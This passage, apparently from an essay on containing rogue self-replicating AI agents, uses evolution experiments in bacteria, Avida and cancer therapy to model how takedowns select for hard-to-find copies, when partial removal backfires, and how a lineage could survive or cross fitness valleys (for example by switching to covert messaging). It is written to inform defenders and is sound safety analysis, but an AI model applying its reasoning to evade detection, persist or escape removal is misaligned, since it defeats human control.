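Izutsu, Lake and colleagues tested the eightfold prediction on *Escherichia coli* in *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution* (2024). They kept 48 populations for 150 days, moving a fraction of each into fresh medium every day. They diluted twelve populations 2-fold, twelve 8-fold, twelve 100-fold and twelve 1,000-fold, and all grew back to about 500 million cells before the next transfer. Even the 1,000-fold dilution left several hundred thousand cells, so the populations were always large.

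Each population began as an equal mixture of two strains that grew equally well but formed red or white colonies on a test plate. When a beneficial mutation spread in one strain, the ratio of red to white shifted. The researchers excluded two populations in each treatment because their ratios shifted from the first day, as their founding cells already carried mutations that affected growth.

The prediction failed. Sweeps began earlier under deeper dilution. After 150 days, the bacteria from the 100-fold and 1,000-fold treatments were significantly fitter than those from the 8-fold treatment, and did not differ significantly from each other. The 100-fold bacteria were fitter than the 8-fold ones even when they competed under 8-fold dilution.

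Computer simulations of the same design showed why. With a beneficial mutation rate of one in 100 billion, a population produced one improvement about every 200 daily cycles, and 8-fold dilution gave the greatest gains, as Wahl and colleagues had predicted. With the rate estimated for real *E. coli*, 1.7 in a million, each cycle produced hundreds of improvements, and dilutions of about 100-fold gave the greatest gains. The improvements competed with one another, so losing most of them in a cut mattered less, and the extra growth after a deeper cut helped the best ones spread.

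The simulations also suggest that random cuts may have little lasting effect on a population that regrows to a very large size. Over the last 500 of 1,500 transfers, simulated populations gained fitness at similar rates whether the dilution was 2-fold or 100,000-fold. Even when each cut reduced 500 million cells to 5,000, the daily regrowth produced plenty of new beneficial mutations.

A rogue population that cycled between 1,000 and 64,000 copies could fall on either side of this divide, depending on U. At its effective size of 3,500, 4NU ln N is about 1.1 if U is 0.00001, which puts the population at the edge of the mutation-limited regime. If agents improved themselves on purpose and U were 0.01, 4NU ln N would be about 1,100, and improvements would compete as they did in the bacteria.

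With twofold dilution, none of 100 simulated populations showed a clear sweep within 150 transfers, but nine of the ten real ones did. The real bacteria had gained about 24 per cent in fitness when tested with twofold dilution and only 6 per cent when tested with 100-fold dilution, so they had adapted to something other than fast growth. Izutsu and colleagues suggest that the bacteria may have started growing sooner after each transfer, or come to tolerate the waste that built up when half the old medium stayed in the tube. A schedule of cuts can therefore change which traits are advantageous, as well as how fast they spread.

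### Cuts combined with an antibiotic

Real takedowns would come on top of other pressures. In *Bottleneck size and selection level reproducibly impact evolution of antibiotic resistance*, Mahrt, Tietze and colleagues (2021) varied both the size of the cuts and the strength of drug selection in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. They counted the cells at each of 16 transfers and passed on either 50,000 or 5 million. The bacteria grew without a drug, or with enough to inhibit growth by 20 or 80 per cent. The researchers ran the experiment with gentamicin and again with ciprofloxacin, with eight populations for each combination. The number of cells passed on was the main influence on the harmonic mean of population size.

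Under the strong dose, the larger transfers produced more resistance, as the theory suggests. With ciprofloxacin, seven of the eight populations given the strong dose and small transfers died out. The drug kept them from growing back after each cut, so they produced fewer resistant cells, and those cells had less chance to spread. In *Population Bottlenecks Strongly Affect the Evolutionary Dynamics of Antibiotic Persistence*, most *E. coli* populations given daily high doses of amikacin also went extinct under the heaviest dilution, which at first passed on only about 60 living cells.

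Under the weak dose, the pattern reversed, and only the populations with small transfers evolved high resistance. In the gentamicin experiment, the large populations had filled with variants of the gene *ptsP*, which gave modest resistance but grew well when the drug was weak. Variants of *pmrB* gave more resistance but lost to the *ptsP* variants in direct competition. In the small populations, chance played a larger part in which variants survived, and the weak drug let the survivors recover quickly enough to spread.

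Small transfers also made the outcome harder to predict. Populations with large transfers tended to change in the same few genes, while populations with small transfers adapted in more varied ways, and their new variants became common later. Mahrt and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that did not follow this pattern. Both the strongest and the weakest cuts led to changes in the same main resistance gene, and intermediate cuts led to more varied changes.

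This is a reason for defenders not to pair deep cuts with otherwise mild pressure. The population may adapt more slowly at first, but it could also end up with a strong defence that competition would have kept rare in a larger population, and defenders would find it harder to predict which defence that would be.

### Crossing a fitness valley

In Handel and Rozen's simulations, the small populations that reached better combinations of mutations had crossed what biologists call a fitness valley. In a fitness valley, two changes are each useless or harmful alone but beneficial together, so a lineage has to get worse before it can get better. For example, suppose that rogue copies contact one another directly, which helps them but lets defenders trace them. A copy that stops loses the others' help, but if it also learns to leave messages on a public website, it does better than before.

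A very small population can cross a fitness valley because chance sometimes spreads the harmful change to every copy. Under the geneticist Motoo Kimura's standard formula, a change that reduces fitness by 10 per cent has about a 3.5 per cent chance of taking over a population of ten, but only about a one in two billion chance in a population of 100.

A large population can also acquire both changes while selection keeps the harmful one rare. If the population is big enough, some copies always carry the harmful change, and one of them may acquire the second before its lineage dies out. Suppose one new copy in 1,000 has the harmful change, one in 100,000 has the other, and copies with both are 10 per cent better than the original. If nothing reverses the harmful change in the meantime, the approximate waits are as follows.

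| Copies running | How the population crosses | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Chance spreads the harmful change first | 30,000 generations |
| 100 | A rare carrier acquires the other change | 500,000 generations |
| 1,000 | A rare carrier acquires the other change | 50,000 generations |
| 100,000 | A rare carrier acquires the other change | 500 generations |

The population of 100 is at the greatest disadvantage because it is too large for chance to outweigh selection and too small to have many carriers. *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations* (LaBar and Adami, 2016) cites theoretical work by Weissman and colleagues, and by Ochs and Desai, that found the same disadvantage for populations of intermediate size.

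LaBar and Adami looked for the effect in Avida, a system like Tierra in which small programs copy themselves and compete for processor time. A program ran faster if it evolved to perform certain logical operations, which the researchers counted as traits. They started with a 15-instruction program and ran 100 populations of each size, from 10 to 10,000 programs, for 250,000 generations. The surviving populations of ten evolved a median of four traits. Populations of 1,000 and 10,000 evolved a median of one, and those of intermediate size evolved a median of none.

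The populations of ten got there by accumulating slightly harmful insertions, which made their programs longer. Later mutations turned some of the extra instructions into useful ones. The largest populations instead gained rare insertions that helped immediately. But 47 of the 100 populations of ten died out, and the median of four excludes them. Their longer programs had picked up so many harmful mutations that they could no longer produce working offspring. When LaBar and Adami made deletions nine times as common as insertions, programs could not easily grow longer. Only one of the populations of ten then died out, but the advantage of being small also disappeared.

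*A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms* describes a different simulation, in which larger populations usually improved faster and further, though the difference became slight above about 1,000 individuals. The Avida result probably needed a minimal starting program, as LaBar and Adami acknowledge. A language model agent already has a lot of spare material in its weights and tools, so it would depend less on accidents to add more.

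Agents could also cross valleys without depending on population size. An agent that worked out why two changes belong together could make both at once. It could also save a worse version until the second change turned up, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive allowed. Defenders therefore can't count on a valley to delay an agent that can plan, even in a small population.

### Why software does not decay in the same way

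Small biological populations also tend to lose fitness. Most mutations with any effect are harmful, and in a small population a slightly harmful one can spread to every member by chance. In asexual organisms, the lineage with the fewest harmful mutations can die out by chance, and only an unlikely reverse mutation can restore it. Repeated losses of the best remaining lineage, a process known as Muller's ratchet, lower fitness and can end in extinction. The ocean algae in *Multi-trait diversification in marine diatoms in constant and warmed environments* showed this kind of decline. Repeated bottlenecks cut their growth rates by 17 to 65 per cent on average, and after the bottlenecks ended the rates recovered to about 20 per cent below their starting level.

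Populations that have long been small can become less vulnerable to losing fitness. In *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, LaBar and Adami (2017) evolved Avida populations of 100 and of 10,000 for 100,000 generations, then used the most common program from each to start ten new populations of 50. Over 1,000 generations, programs from the large populations lost a median of 6 per cent of their fitness, and those from the small ones lost 1 per cent. Small populations cannot keep a design that many slightly harmful mutations could degrade, so they end up with designs in which fewer of the possible mutations are slightly harmful.

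Their mathematical model compares two designs, a better one that takes two small improvements to reach and a slightly worse one that takes a single large improvement. Small populations favour the second design, and the switch comes at a population of

N = 1 + ln(1/κ) / 2ε

Here ε is how much worse the second design is, and κ is the rate of beneficial mutations divided by their average benefit. If ε and κ are both 0.01, the switch comes at about 230 individuals.

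Very little of this carries over to AIs. Programs in Avida decayed because the researchers added errors, at a rate of one per 100 instructions copied. An AI's weights and code normally copy exactly, so even a hundred bottlenecks in a row, each of a single copy, would leave them unchanged.

Only what agents rewrite could decay. If each copy summarised its notes for its successor, details could disappear at each handover, and a small population would have fewer other copies to recover them from. An agent might also make a bad edit and pass it on before anybody noticed, which Harris's locked copies guard against. But a lineage can undo all of this with one untouched copy of its files, so defenders who have reduced a population to a handful should not expect the remaining agents to deteriorate until they die out.

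A lineage that copies itself exactly is still vulnerable to changes around it. If its code never changes, it will find fewer ways into new machines as their owners patch them. Defenders would also recognise identical files more easily than varied ones, because after analysing one copy they could search every host for the same code.

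## How a takedown selects its survivors

A host that wipes machines without knowing what runs on them removes the same proportion of hard-to-find copies as of ordinary ones. Defenders who search for copies and remove the ones they find will mostly miss the hard-to-find ones. Even if both methods remove the same number of copies, searching can leave a population with a much larger share of hard-to-find copies.

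Suppose a rogue population has 100,000 copies, and 100 of them have a trait that makes them hard to find and that their successors inherit. A takedown removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and 10 per cent of the hard-to-find ones. Both kinds of survivor then multiply a hundredfold, and the defenders repeat the same takedown.

| Stage | Ordinary copies | Hard-to-find copies | Hard-to-find share |
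|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first takedown | 99,900 | 100 | 0.1% |
| After the first takedown | 999 | 90 | 8% |
| After hundredfold regrowth | 99,900 | 9,000 | 8% |
| After the second takedown | 999 | 8,100 | 89% |

The first takedown leaves about 1,100 copies and the second about 9,100. If the population then grew back to its previous size, a third takedown would remove only about a fifth of it.

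A random takedown of the same size as the first would also leave about 1,100 copies, but on average only one of them would be hard to find. About a third of the time, it would remove all 100 hard-to-find copies.

An ordinary copy has a 1 per cent chance of surviving each takedown and a hard-to-find copy has a 90 per cent chance, so each takedown multiplies the ratio of hard-to-find to ordinary copies by 90. Hundredfold regrowth takes between six and seven doublings, so this is equivalent to a selective advantage of about 97 per cent per generation, compared with 10 per cent in the earlier examples. Hiding could therefore spread even if it slowed multiplication. If hard-to-find copies multiplied 10 per cent more slowly in each generation, they would still make up about 80 per cent of the copies left after the second takedown.

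The copies that defenders seize are not representative of the ones they miss. In the second takedown, hard-to-find copies make up less than 1 per cent of those removed and 89 per cent of those left running.

### Where hard-to-find copies come from

The 100 hard-to-find copies in the example existed before the defenders acted. Biologists call such variants standing variation. A copy that survives because of an inherited trait it already had is a pre-adapted survivor. Hard-to-find variants may also arise while the population is shrinking, or later among the remaining copies.

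Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a shrinking population recovers because a variant that can grow under the new conditions spreads. H. Allen Orr and Robert Unckless calculated in 2008 how likely this is when the variant arises during the decline. *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless 2014) extends the analysis to variants already present when the decline begins. Orr and Unckless had endangered species in mind, but they point out that a doctor treating an infection faces the same problem and wants the population to die out, as a defender against rogue AIs would.

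Suppose that N₀ copies are running when the takedown begins and that a share p₀ of them are hard to find. Under sustained removal, the number of ordinary copies falls by a fraction d each generation. Each new copy has a chance u of being hard to find when its parent is not. A hard-to-find copy leaves 1 − d + s successors on average, so its lineage can grow only if its advantage s is larger than d. The chance of rescue is then about

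1 − e^(−2(s − d)(N₀p₀ + N₀u/d))

N₀p₀ is the number of hard-to-find copies at the start. N₀u/d is the number that arise during the decline, because a population that shrinks by a fraction d each generation runs N₀/d copies in total before it disappears. Each variant has a chance of about 2(s − d) of founding a lasting lineage, which is Haldane's approximation, 2s, with d subtracted from s. The formula assumes that conditions change suddenly, that one variant trait is enough for survival, and that the variants start out rare.

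The table applies it to a population in which u is 0.00001, five copies in 100,000 are hard to find at the start, and their lineages grow by 5 per cent per generation during the takedown. The middle columns give averages.

| Copies at the start | Fall in ordinary copies per generation | Hard-to-find copies at the start | Hard-to-find copies arising during the fall | Chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
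| 100,000 | 2% | 5 | 50 | 99.6% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 5 | 5 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 0.5 | 5 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |

Acting while the population is small reduces both the number of hard-to-find copies at the start and the number that arise as it shrinks. Cutting the population quickly reduces only the number that arise later. In the extreme case, where ordinary copies stop reproducing immediately, *Adapt or perish* (2020) concludes that only variants that already exist can rescue the population. For 100,000 copies, the chance of rescue in this example would still be 39 per cent.

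Orr and Unckless found that existing variants are a likelier source of rescue than new mutations when the share of the population already carrying the variant (p₀) is greater than the mutation rate (u) divided by the rate of decline (d). The variant's advantage and the size of the population do not affect this comparison. In simulations of 10,000 individuals whose numbers fell by a third of a per cent per generation, existing variants became the main source once about three individuals in 10,000 carried the trait, as the formula predicted. If hiding has a disadvantage before the takedown, such as slower copying, selection will have kept hard-to-find copies rare. Existing variants are then the likelier source only if that disadvantage is smaller than the fall per generation. The faster defenders cut the population, the more its survival depends on variants that existed before the takedown.

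A takedown can be failing even while the number of copies falls. Suppose that, in the second row of the table, one of the five hard-to-find copies founds a lineage that survives. The total would fall for about 40 generations, to a low of around 100 copies, about four in five of them hard to find. If a generation lasts two days, defenders would see numbers fall for almost three months before they began to rise. Surviving lineages tend to be those that were lucky early on, so this one would grow as though it had started with ten copies instead of one.

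In this model, a population either adapts or dies out, but a rogue population might do neither for a long time, because some ordinary copies could sit in places that defenders cannot search. If M copies remain for T generations, they produce about M × u × T new hard-to-find copies. A remnant of 1,000 would produce one every 100 generations on average, and would take 500 generations to produce as many hard-to-find copies as the population of 100,000 contained at the start. If each had the same 10 per cent chance of founding a lasting lineage, the average wait for a successful one would be 1,000 generations, or 10,000 for a remnant of 100. Keeping the remnant small slows adaptation only by reducing the number of new hard-to-find copies. It does nothing about those that survived the takedown, and if any did, the defenders have already lost most of the delay they hoped to gain.

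### Resistance that came before the attack

In the early twentieth century, biologists disagreed about whether bacteria became resistant to a virus because it attacked them or whether a few were already resistant. Either way, a culture would die off and then grow back from resistant survivors. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, distinguished between the two explanations by counting survivors in many separate cultures.

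If the virus caused the resistance, every bacterium would have the same small chance of surviving, and the variance in the number of survivors across similar cultures would be about equal to the average. If resistance arose by mutation while the cultures were growing, the variance would be far larger, because a mutation in the last division leaves one or two resistant cells, while a mutation ten divisions earlier leaves a thousand or more. Luria and Delbrück compared this with a slot machine, which usually returns less than the average and occasionally pays out a jackpot.

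Luria and Delbrück started each culture of *E. coli* with 50 to 500 cells, so few that probably none was resistant to the test virus. After the bacteria had multiplied to hundreds of millions or more, they spread them on plates covered with the virus and counted the colonies that grew. Ten samples from a single culture contained 16.7 resistant bacteria on average, with a variance of 15, which showed that the counting method was reliable. Samples from nine separate cultures contained 26.8 on average, with a variance of 1,217. In another series of 87 cultures, 29 had no resistant bacteria and 17 had exactly one, but four had more than 200.

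Luria and Delbrück regarded this as proof that the resistance they studied arose independently of the virus, but left open whether the same was true in other cases. *What is mutation?* describes how bacteria under stress, such as starvation, raise their own mutation rate, so some variants do arise because of the stress. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, add that the results might have been harder to interpret with a different strain of *E. coli*, because biologists have since found other ways in which bacteria resist viruses.

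AI agents could gain resistance in both ways. Some copies might already be hard to find when the takedown began. Others might notice that copies were disappearing, work out why and change their own setup, much like the process imagined by the biologists who thought the virus caused resistance. Such changes would raise u in the rescue formula during the decline, making a fast takedown more useful because agents would have less time to respond.

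Defenders could in principle use Luria and Delbrück's test to tell whether survivors were already hard to find before a takedown or changed in response to it. If defenders took down many separate groups of similar size and found no survivors in most groups but many in a few, the survivors had probably been hard to find beforehand. Similar numbers in every group would suggest that the survivors were either lucky or responding to the takedown. The test would work only if the groups had not been sharing information and had been equally easy to search, and defenders could rarely be sure of either.

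Because of these jackpots, one successful takedown is also little evidence of how the next will go. *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy* describes the same problem in cancer, where resistance may arise in one tumour but not in an otherwise identical tumour in the same patient. Defenders might completely clear one group of rogue copies, then discover that a second group that looked the same contains a large lineage that is hard to find.

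### Why it matters how large the population has grown

Cancer researchers have extended Luria and Delbrück's reasoning to ask how likely a tumour is to contain resistant cells when treatment starts. *Evolution of resistance during clonal expansion* (Iwasa, Nowak and Michor, 2006) models a tumour that grows from a single treatment-sensitive cell. The chance that it contains resistant cells rises with the product of its size at detection and the mutation rate. At a given size, that chance is higher if more cells have died, because the tumour needed more cell divisions to reach that size.

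*Mathematical models of targeted cancer therapy* gives a formula for the case in which resistant cells grow as fast as the others. The chance that at least one resistant cell exists is 1 − e^(−uMσ), where M is the number of cells. The factor σ accounts for turnover. It is 1 if no cells have died, about 2.6 if there have been 11 new cells for every ten deaths, and about 4.7 if there have been 101 for every 100. Applied to a rogue population that began with one ordinary copy, with u at 0.00001, the formula gives these chances that hard-to-find copies already exist:

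| Copies when defenders act | No copies lost so far | 11 new copies per ten lost | 101 new copies per 100 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 23% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 93% | 99% |

If the population doubled every two days, it would grow from 1,000 copies to 100,000 in about two weeks, and the chance that it contained any hard-to-find copies would rise from 1 to 63 per cent. This is a strong argument from population genetics for acting early.

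The table also counts against weak early measures. Removals that slow growth without stopping it give defenders more time, but the population then goes through more copying before it reaches any given size, so resistant variants have more chances to arise. Defenders could still benefit if they used the extra time to prepare a large takedown. If they only delayed the population's growth to 10,000 copies, it would be more likely to resist a takedown at that size.

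A rogue population might start with very little variation among its copies. If every copy ran the same weights with the same instructions, the population would resemble one of Luria and Delbrück's cultures on the first day, and a method that found one copy would find nearly all of them. It can take a long time for resistant variants to appear. In the leukaemia model in *Fitness Conferred by BCR-ABL Kinase Domain Mutations Determines the Risk of Pre-Existing Resistance in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia*, the expected number of resistant cells reaches about one only six or seven years after the cancer begins.

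For AI agents, it could be much shorter. Copies with identical weights can still differ, since Palisade's agents set up their copies in different ways even in a controlled test. Nobody has checked whether successors inherit these differences or whether the differences make copies easier or harder to find. If agents changed their setups deliberately and one new copy in 100 became harder to find, a population of only 100 copies would have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one such copy. People might also release several versions of an agent, or one already altered to avoid removal. The population would then contain hard-to-find copies from the start, however early defenders acted.

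A smaller population can be more likely to survive than a larger one. Tanaka and Wahl (2022), in *Surviving environmental change*, studied a trait that slightly harms its carriers until conditions change and then becomes essential. Populations of intermediate size are the most likely to die out, because chance rarely spreads the trait through them and few of their members carry it. They are the slowest to cross a fitness valley for the same reason. When the trait reduced its carriers' fitness by 0.1 per cent, the chance of survival could fall as the population grew from 1,000 to 10,000.

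This is unlikely to matter much for a rogue population that defenders hold at a few hundred copies. Tanaka and Wahl assume that the population has reached equilibrium, which takes about 1/u generations. With u at 0.00001 and two-day generations, that is more than 500 years. A higher u would shorten the wait, but in their model the effect disappears when the trait arises often. Their warning about bottlenecks applies sooner. If a takedown leaves five copies and one happens to be hard to find, the population that grows back starts with 20 per cent hard-to-find copies.

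### Whether imperfect control always selects for escape

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write, in a passage that Boudry quotes, that an imperfect containment measure against an evolving organism is "bound to undermine its own efficiency". In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary, they warn that any attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape, unless the control is perfect. Their evidence comes from organisms, chiefly bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics and pests that evolve resistance to pesticides. Nobody has yet observed takedowns selecting among AI agents.

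The example of 100,000 copies fits the rule, since the same takedown removes 99 per cent of the population the first time, 92 per cent the second and about 20 per cent the third. But the example assumes that successors inherit whatever makes a copy hard to find. If copies survived only because they happened to be on machines that nobody checks, their successors elsewhere would be as easy to find as any other copies, and the next takedown would work as well as the last.

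Partial inheritance weakens selection too. Suppose the population doubles each generation but only half of a hard-to-find copy's successors are hard to find. If 90 hard-to-find copies survived the first takedown, there would still be about 90 after the hundredfold regrowth, and hard-to-find copies would make up about 7 per cent of the second takedown's survivors instead of 89 per cent. *Evolutionary Rescue Through Partly Heritable Phenotypic Variability* models a similar case, in which some carriers of a variant do not show the helpful trait. The variant's chance of becoming established depends critically on whether its first carrier shows the trait.

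Investigators could test for inheritance by restarting seized copies in isolation, letting them make successors, and comparing how easily detection tools find each generation. This would be one way to run the kind of test Rana and Singh want from regulators, but it would reveal little about copies nobody had seized.

Selection also cannot favour a variant that does not exist. If all 100,000 copies were equally easy to find, a takedown that removed 99 per cent of them would leave 1,000 survivors that had been lucky. The rule would hold only once a hard-to-find variant arose. If each new copy had a probability u of 0.00001 of being such a variant, regrowth from 1,000 copies to 100,000 would produce about one on average, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one. After two such regrowths the chance would be 86 per cent. Defenders who kept the survivors from growing back would have much longer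 before one arose. Boudry mentions smallpox as the only infectious disease that humans have eradicated, which shows how hard eradication is. But smallpox is also a counterexample to "bound to", because the virus died out without evolving a way around vaccination, even though vaccination never reached everybody.

Whether control selects "most strongly" for escape depends on how severe the control is. A takedown that removes 10 per cent of ordinary copies each generation, and none of the hard-to-find ones, gives those copies an 11 per cent advantage. A variant that copied itself 20 per cent faster would spread more quickly, even if defenders found it as easily as any other. Hiding becomes the most valuable trait only when removal is heavy. Other measures select for other traits. Compute denial, for example, favours copies that need less computing power, which may be no harder to find.

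The rule also assumes that the defenders' methods do not change. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid recognition, and defenders have kept updating their tools for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. But people write most new malware, and an agent might revise itself much faster. Better detection between takedowns could still make a large difference. If the defenders in the example had learned to remove 90 per cent of the hard-to-find copies by the second takedown, instead of 10 per cent, about 1,900 copies would have survived instead of 9,100. To learn that, they would have had to recognise the ten hard-to-find copies among the nearly 99,000 they removed the first time.

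## How hard to cut, and with how many measures at once

A heavier takedown leaves fewer copies running, so new variants appear more slowly, but it also gives hard-to-find copies a larger advantage over the rest. Doctors have argued about the same trade-off for more than a century, because a stronger dose of a drug kills more microbes or tumour cells but also favours the resistant ones more.

### Hitting hard and competitive release

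In 1913 the German physician Paul Ehrlich advised doctors to hit infections hard and early, and much standard treatment still aims to clear them as fast as possible. *The Evolution of Drug Resistance and the Curious Orthodoxy of Aggressive Chemotherapy* (Read, Day and Huijben, 2011) gives two arguments for this approach. A smaller population of microbes produces fewer mutants, and a high dose kills partly resistant microbes before they can acquire the further mutations needed for full resistance. A rogue AI lineage could improve in similar steps, because a copy that evades a weak detection tool survives long enough to leave successors, some of which might evade a better tool.

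Read and colleagues accept that fewer microbes means fewer new mutants, but they object that some microbes are often resistant before treatment starts. Drug-sensitive microbes compete with resistant ones for resources, so killing all the sensitive ones lets the resistant ones multiply freely, which biologists call competitive release. In one experiment, the researchers infected mice with a million drug-sensitive malaria parasites and ten resistant ones. In untreated mice, the sensitive parasites kept the resistant ones at very low numbers. In mice given four daily doses of the drug, the sensitive parasites collapsed and the resistant ones took over. Huijben, Bell and colleagues (2013), in *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens*, found that lighter treatment of infected mice cut the probability of passing on resistance more than 150-fold, and the mice did just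 as well.

Read and colleagues recommend imposing no more selection than the patient's health requires. They make an exception for HIV, which mutates so readily that new resistance is the greater danger. Rogue agents that often found ways to hide would be more like HIV in this respect, so the case for keeping their numbers down would be stronger.

Competitive release could happen among rogue copies if they were short of computing power. If 100,000 copies fill a carrying capacity of 100,000, hard-to-find copies cannot on average increase in number. A takedown that leaves 1,100 copies frees about 99 per cent of the computing power, and the hard-to-find survivors then multiply at almost the full rate, r.

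Defenders can take away the freed resources, which doctors usually can't do. They could patch each machine and close each account as they removed the copy using it. In the earlier example, 8 per cent of the survivors were hard to find, so a population that regrew to 100,000 copies would include about 8,000 hard-to-find ones. If defenders had permanently closed 95 per cent of the capacity, the population could regrow to only 5,000, of which about 400 would be hard to find.

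### Why partial removal can be the worst choice

*Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?* (Day and Read, 2016) explains why the risk of resistance tends to be greatest at intermediate doses. The risk from new mutants depends on how often they appear, multiplied by the chance that each one founds a lasting lineage. A higher dose makes mutants rarer by killing the microbes that produce them, but it also removes their competitors, so each mutant is more likely to succeed. The risk is low with no drug, because competitors suppress nearly all resistant mutants, and at extreme doses, because even the resistant microbes die.

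The logistic model gives a similar result for a rogue population. Suppose that it would grow by 20 per cent per generation (r = 0.2) without crowding or removal, that K is 100,000, and that one new copy in 100,000 is hard to find (u = 0.00001). Defenders remove a fraction c of the ordinary copies each generation and none of the hard-to-find ones. As before, the ordinary copies settle at K(1 − c/r). A hard-to-find copy faces the same crowding but no removal, so its lineage grows by c per generation and has a chance of about 2c of establishing. The number of hard-to-find variants that establish per generation is then about

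2uKc(1 − c/r)

This is zero when c is zero or r, and largest when c is half of r. The table uses the full equation for the chance of survival because 2c overestimates it when removal is heavy.

| Removal per generation | Ordinary copies running | Average wait for a hard-to-find variant that establishes | Doubling time of its lineage | Rough time until 50,000 copies are hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
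| Weak (1%) | 95,000 | 53 generations | 70 generations | 600 generations |
| Partial (10%) | 50,000 | 11 generations | 7 generations | 100 generations |
| Near-total (19.8%) | 1,000 | 320 generations | 4 generations | 400 generations |

Partial removal is the worst of the three for slowing adaptation. It leaves 50,000 copies to produce new variants and gives each hard-to-find one a large advantage. Weak removal delays the hard-to-find copies longest but leaves 95,000 copies running. Near-total removal makes successful variants rare, though a lineage that establishes itself doubles every four generations. Simulations by Day and Read showed the same contrast: high drug doses produced few outbreaks of resistant microbes but very large ones, while low doses produced more outbreaks that were usually too small to matter.

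Removing more than 20 per cent of copies per generation would drive the ordinary copies to extinction. The population's survival would then depend on evolutionary rescue, so shrinking it faster would be better.

Day and Read conclude that the best dose for slowing resistance is either the highest that patients can tolerate or the lowest that still works. Two of their simulations differed only in how much the drug affected the resistant strain. The highest dose was best when tolerable doses could suppress that strain too, and the lowest was best when they could not. By analogy, heavy removal suits defenders whose best tools also find most of the hard-to-find copies.

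How hard to cut also depends on what counts as failure. Day and Read contrast their work with a model by Ankomah and Levin, which counted resistance as soon as a single resistant microbe appeared and favoured high doses. Day and Read counted it only once resistant microbes were numerous enough to cause symptoms or spread to others. For defenders, the growth of a hard-to-find lineage would usually matter more than its first copy, since most first copies would disappear by chance.

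All of this depends on hard-to-find copies competing with ordinary ones for the same computing power. If they don't compete, a hard-to-find lineage grows at the full rate no matter how many ordinary copies are running. Removing ordinary copies then reduces the supply of new variants without helping existing ones, so heavier removal is always better.

### Keeping treatable cells alive

If drug-sensitive cells limit the growth of resistant ones, a doctor might deliberately leave some sensitive cells alive. Hansen, Karslake and colleagues (2020), in *Antibiotics can be used to contain drug-resistant bacteria*, tested this with *E. coli* and the antibiotic doxycycline. One culture contained only resistant bacteria, and another contained the same number of resistant bacteria plus about nine times as many sensitive ones. A computer adjusted the drug dose to keep the mixed culture at a set density,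 and gave the other culture identical doses.

When the limit was about half to two-thirds of the carrying capacity, resistant bacteria grown alone passed it in six to nine hours, while the mixed culture stayed below it for more than 18 hours in almost every run. When the researchers halved the limit, both cultures passed it at about the same time, because the bacteria were too sparse to compete much. Even in the successful runs, most of the bacteria in the mixed culture were resistant by the end, so the sensitive ones had delayed the takeover but not prevented it.

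Sensitive cells can also do harm, because some of their offspring become resistant. Hansen, Woods and Read (2017), in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, worked out when the benefit outweighs the harm. If resistance costs a cell nothing, the two effects balance when the number of resistant cells is

u(K − P)

Here u is the share of sensitive cells' offspring that become resistant, K is the population size at which crowding would stop replication, and P is the largest population the doctor will tolerate. Keeping sensitive cells alive slows the growth of resistance if there are more resistant cells than this threshold, and speeds it up if there are fewer.

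For a rogue population with K = 100,000 and P = 50,000, the balance is half a copy if u is 0.00001, so tolerating ordinary copies would help as soon as a single hard-to-find copy existed. If one new copy in 100 were hard to find, the balance would be 500. Below that number, the tolerated copies would produce new hard-to-find ones faster than they held back the existing ones. If hiding also halved a copy's rate of replication, the balance would double from 500 to 1,000, because slow-growing variants need less suppressing.

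Cancer doctors have tried the idea on patients in a treatment called adaptive therapy. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, treated 17 men whose prostate cancer had spread and was growing despite treatment to lower testosterone. Abiraterone stops tumours from making their own testosterone, and doctors normally give it continuously until it fails. They instead paused it when a patient's level of PSA, a blood protein that roughly tracks the amount of cancer, had fallen by more than half, and restarted it when PSA returned to its original level. During the pauses, the drug-sensitive cells were supposed to recover faster than the resistant ones and crowd them out.

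The median time until scans showed the cancer growing again was 33.5 months in the adaptive group, compared with 14.3 months for 16 men on continuous treatment. Median survival was 58.5 months, compared with 31.3. Four men in the adaptive group were still free of progression after 53 to 70 months, while the cancer had progressed in all 16 men on continuous treatment. The adaptive group took no abiraterone for 46 per cent of their time in the trial.

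The comparison is weak because nobody assigned the men to treatments at random. The researchers used hospital records to find the 16 controls, who had met the entry criteria but chosen standard treatment, and patients who choose an experimental trial may differ in ways that records do not show. Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, criticised an earlier report on 11 of the patients for giving too little detail about them, ignoring known confounders and making improper comparisons with historical controls. Mistry concluded that patients should stay on continuous treatment until a randomised trial had been done.

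In their *Response to Mistry* (2021), Zhang and colleagues agreed that the controls were imperfect, but pointed out that the two groups had similar tumour grades and initial PSA levels. They had planned a randomised trial, but doctors had since begun to give abiraterone earlier in the disease, which changed the standard treatment the trial would have used for comparison.

Earlier trials that paused hormone treatment on a fixed schedule found little or no difference in cancer outcomes, according to *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer*. Zhang and colleagues attribute one such result to the trial's design, which began with eight months of continuous treatment. In their simulations, this nearly wiped out the sensitive cells before the first pause. They also think they overtreated many of their own patients, because scans and appointments were months apart and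 some men stayed on the drug after their PSA had fallen by more than 90 per cent. Their simulations suggest that pausing after a 20 per cent fall would have worked better. These explanations fit the theory but don't test it independently, because the researchers fitted their model to the same patients.

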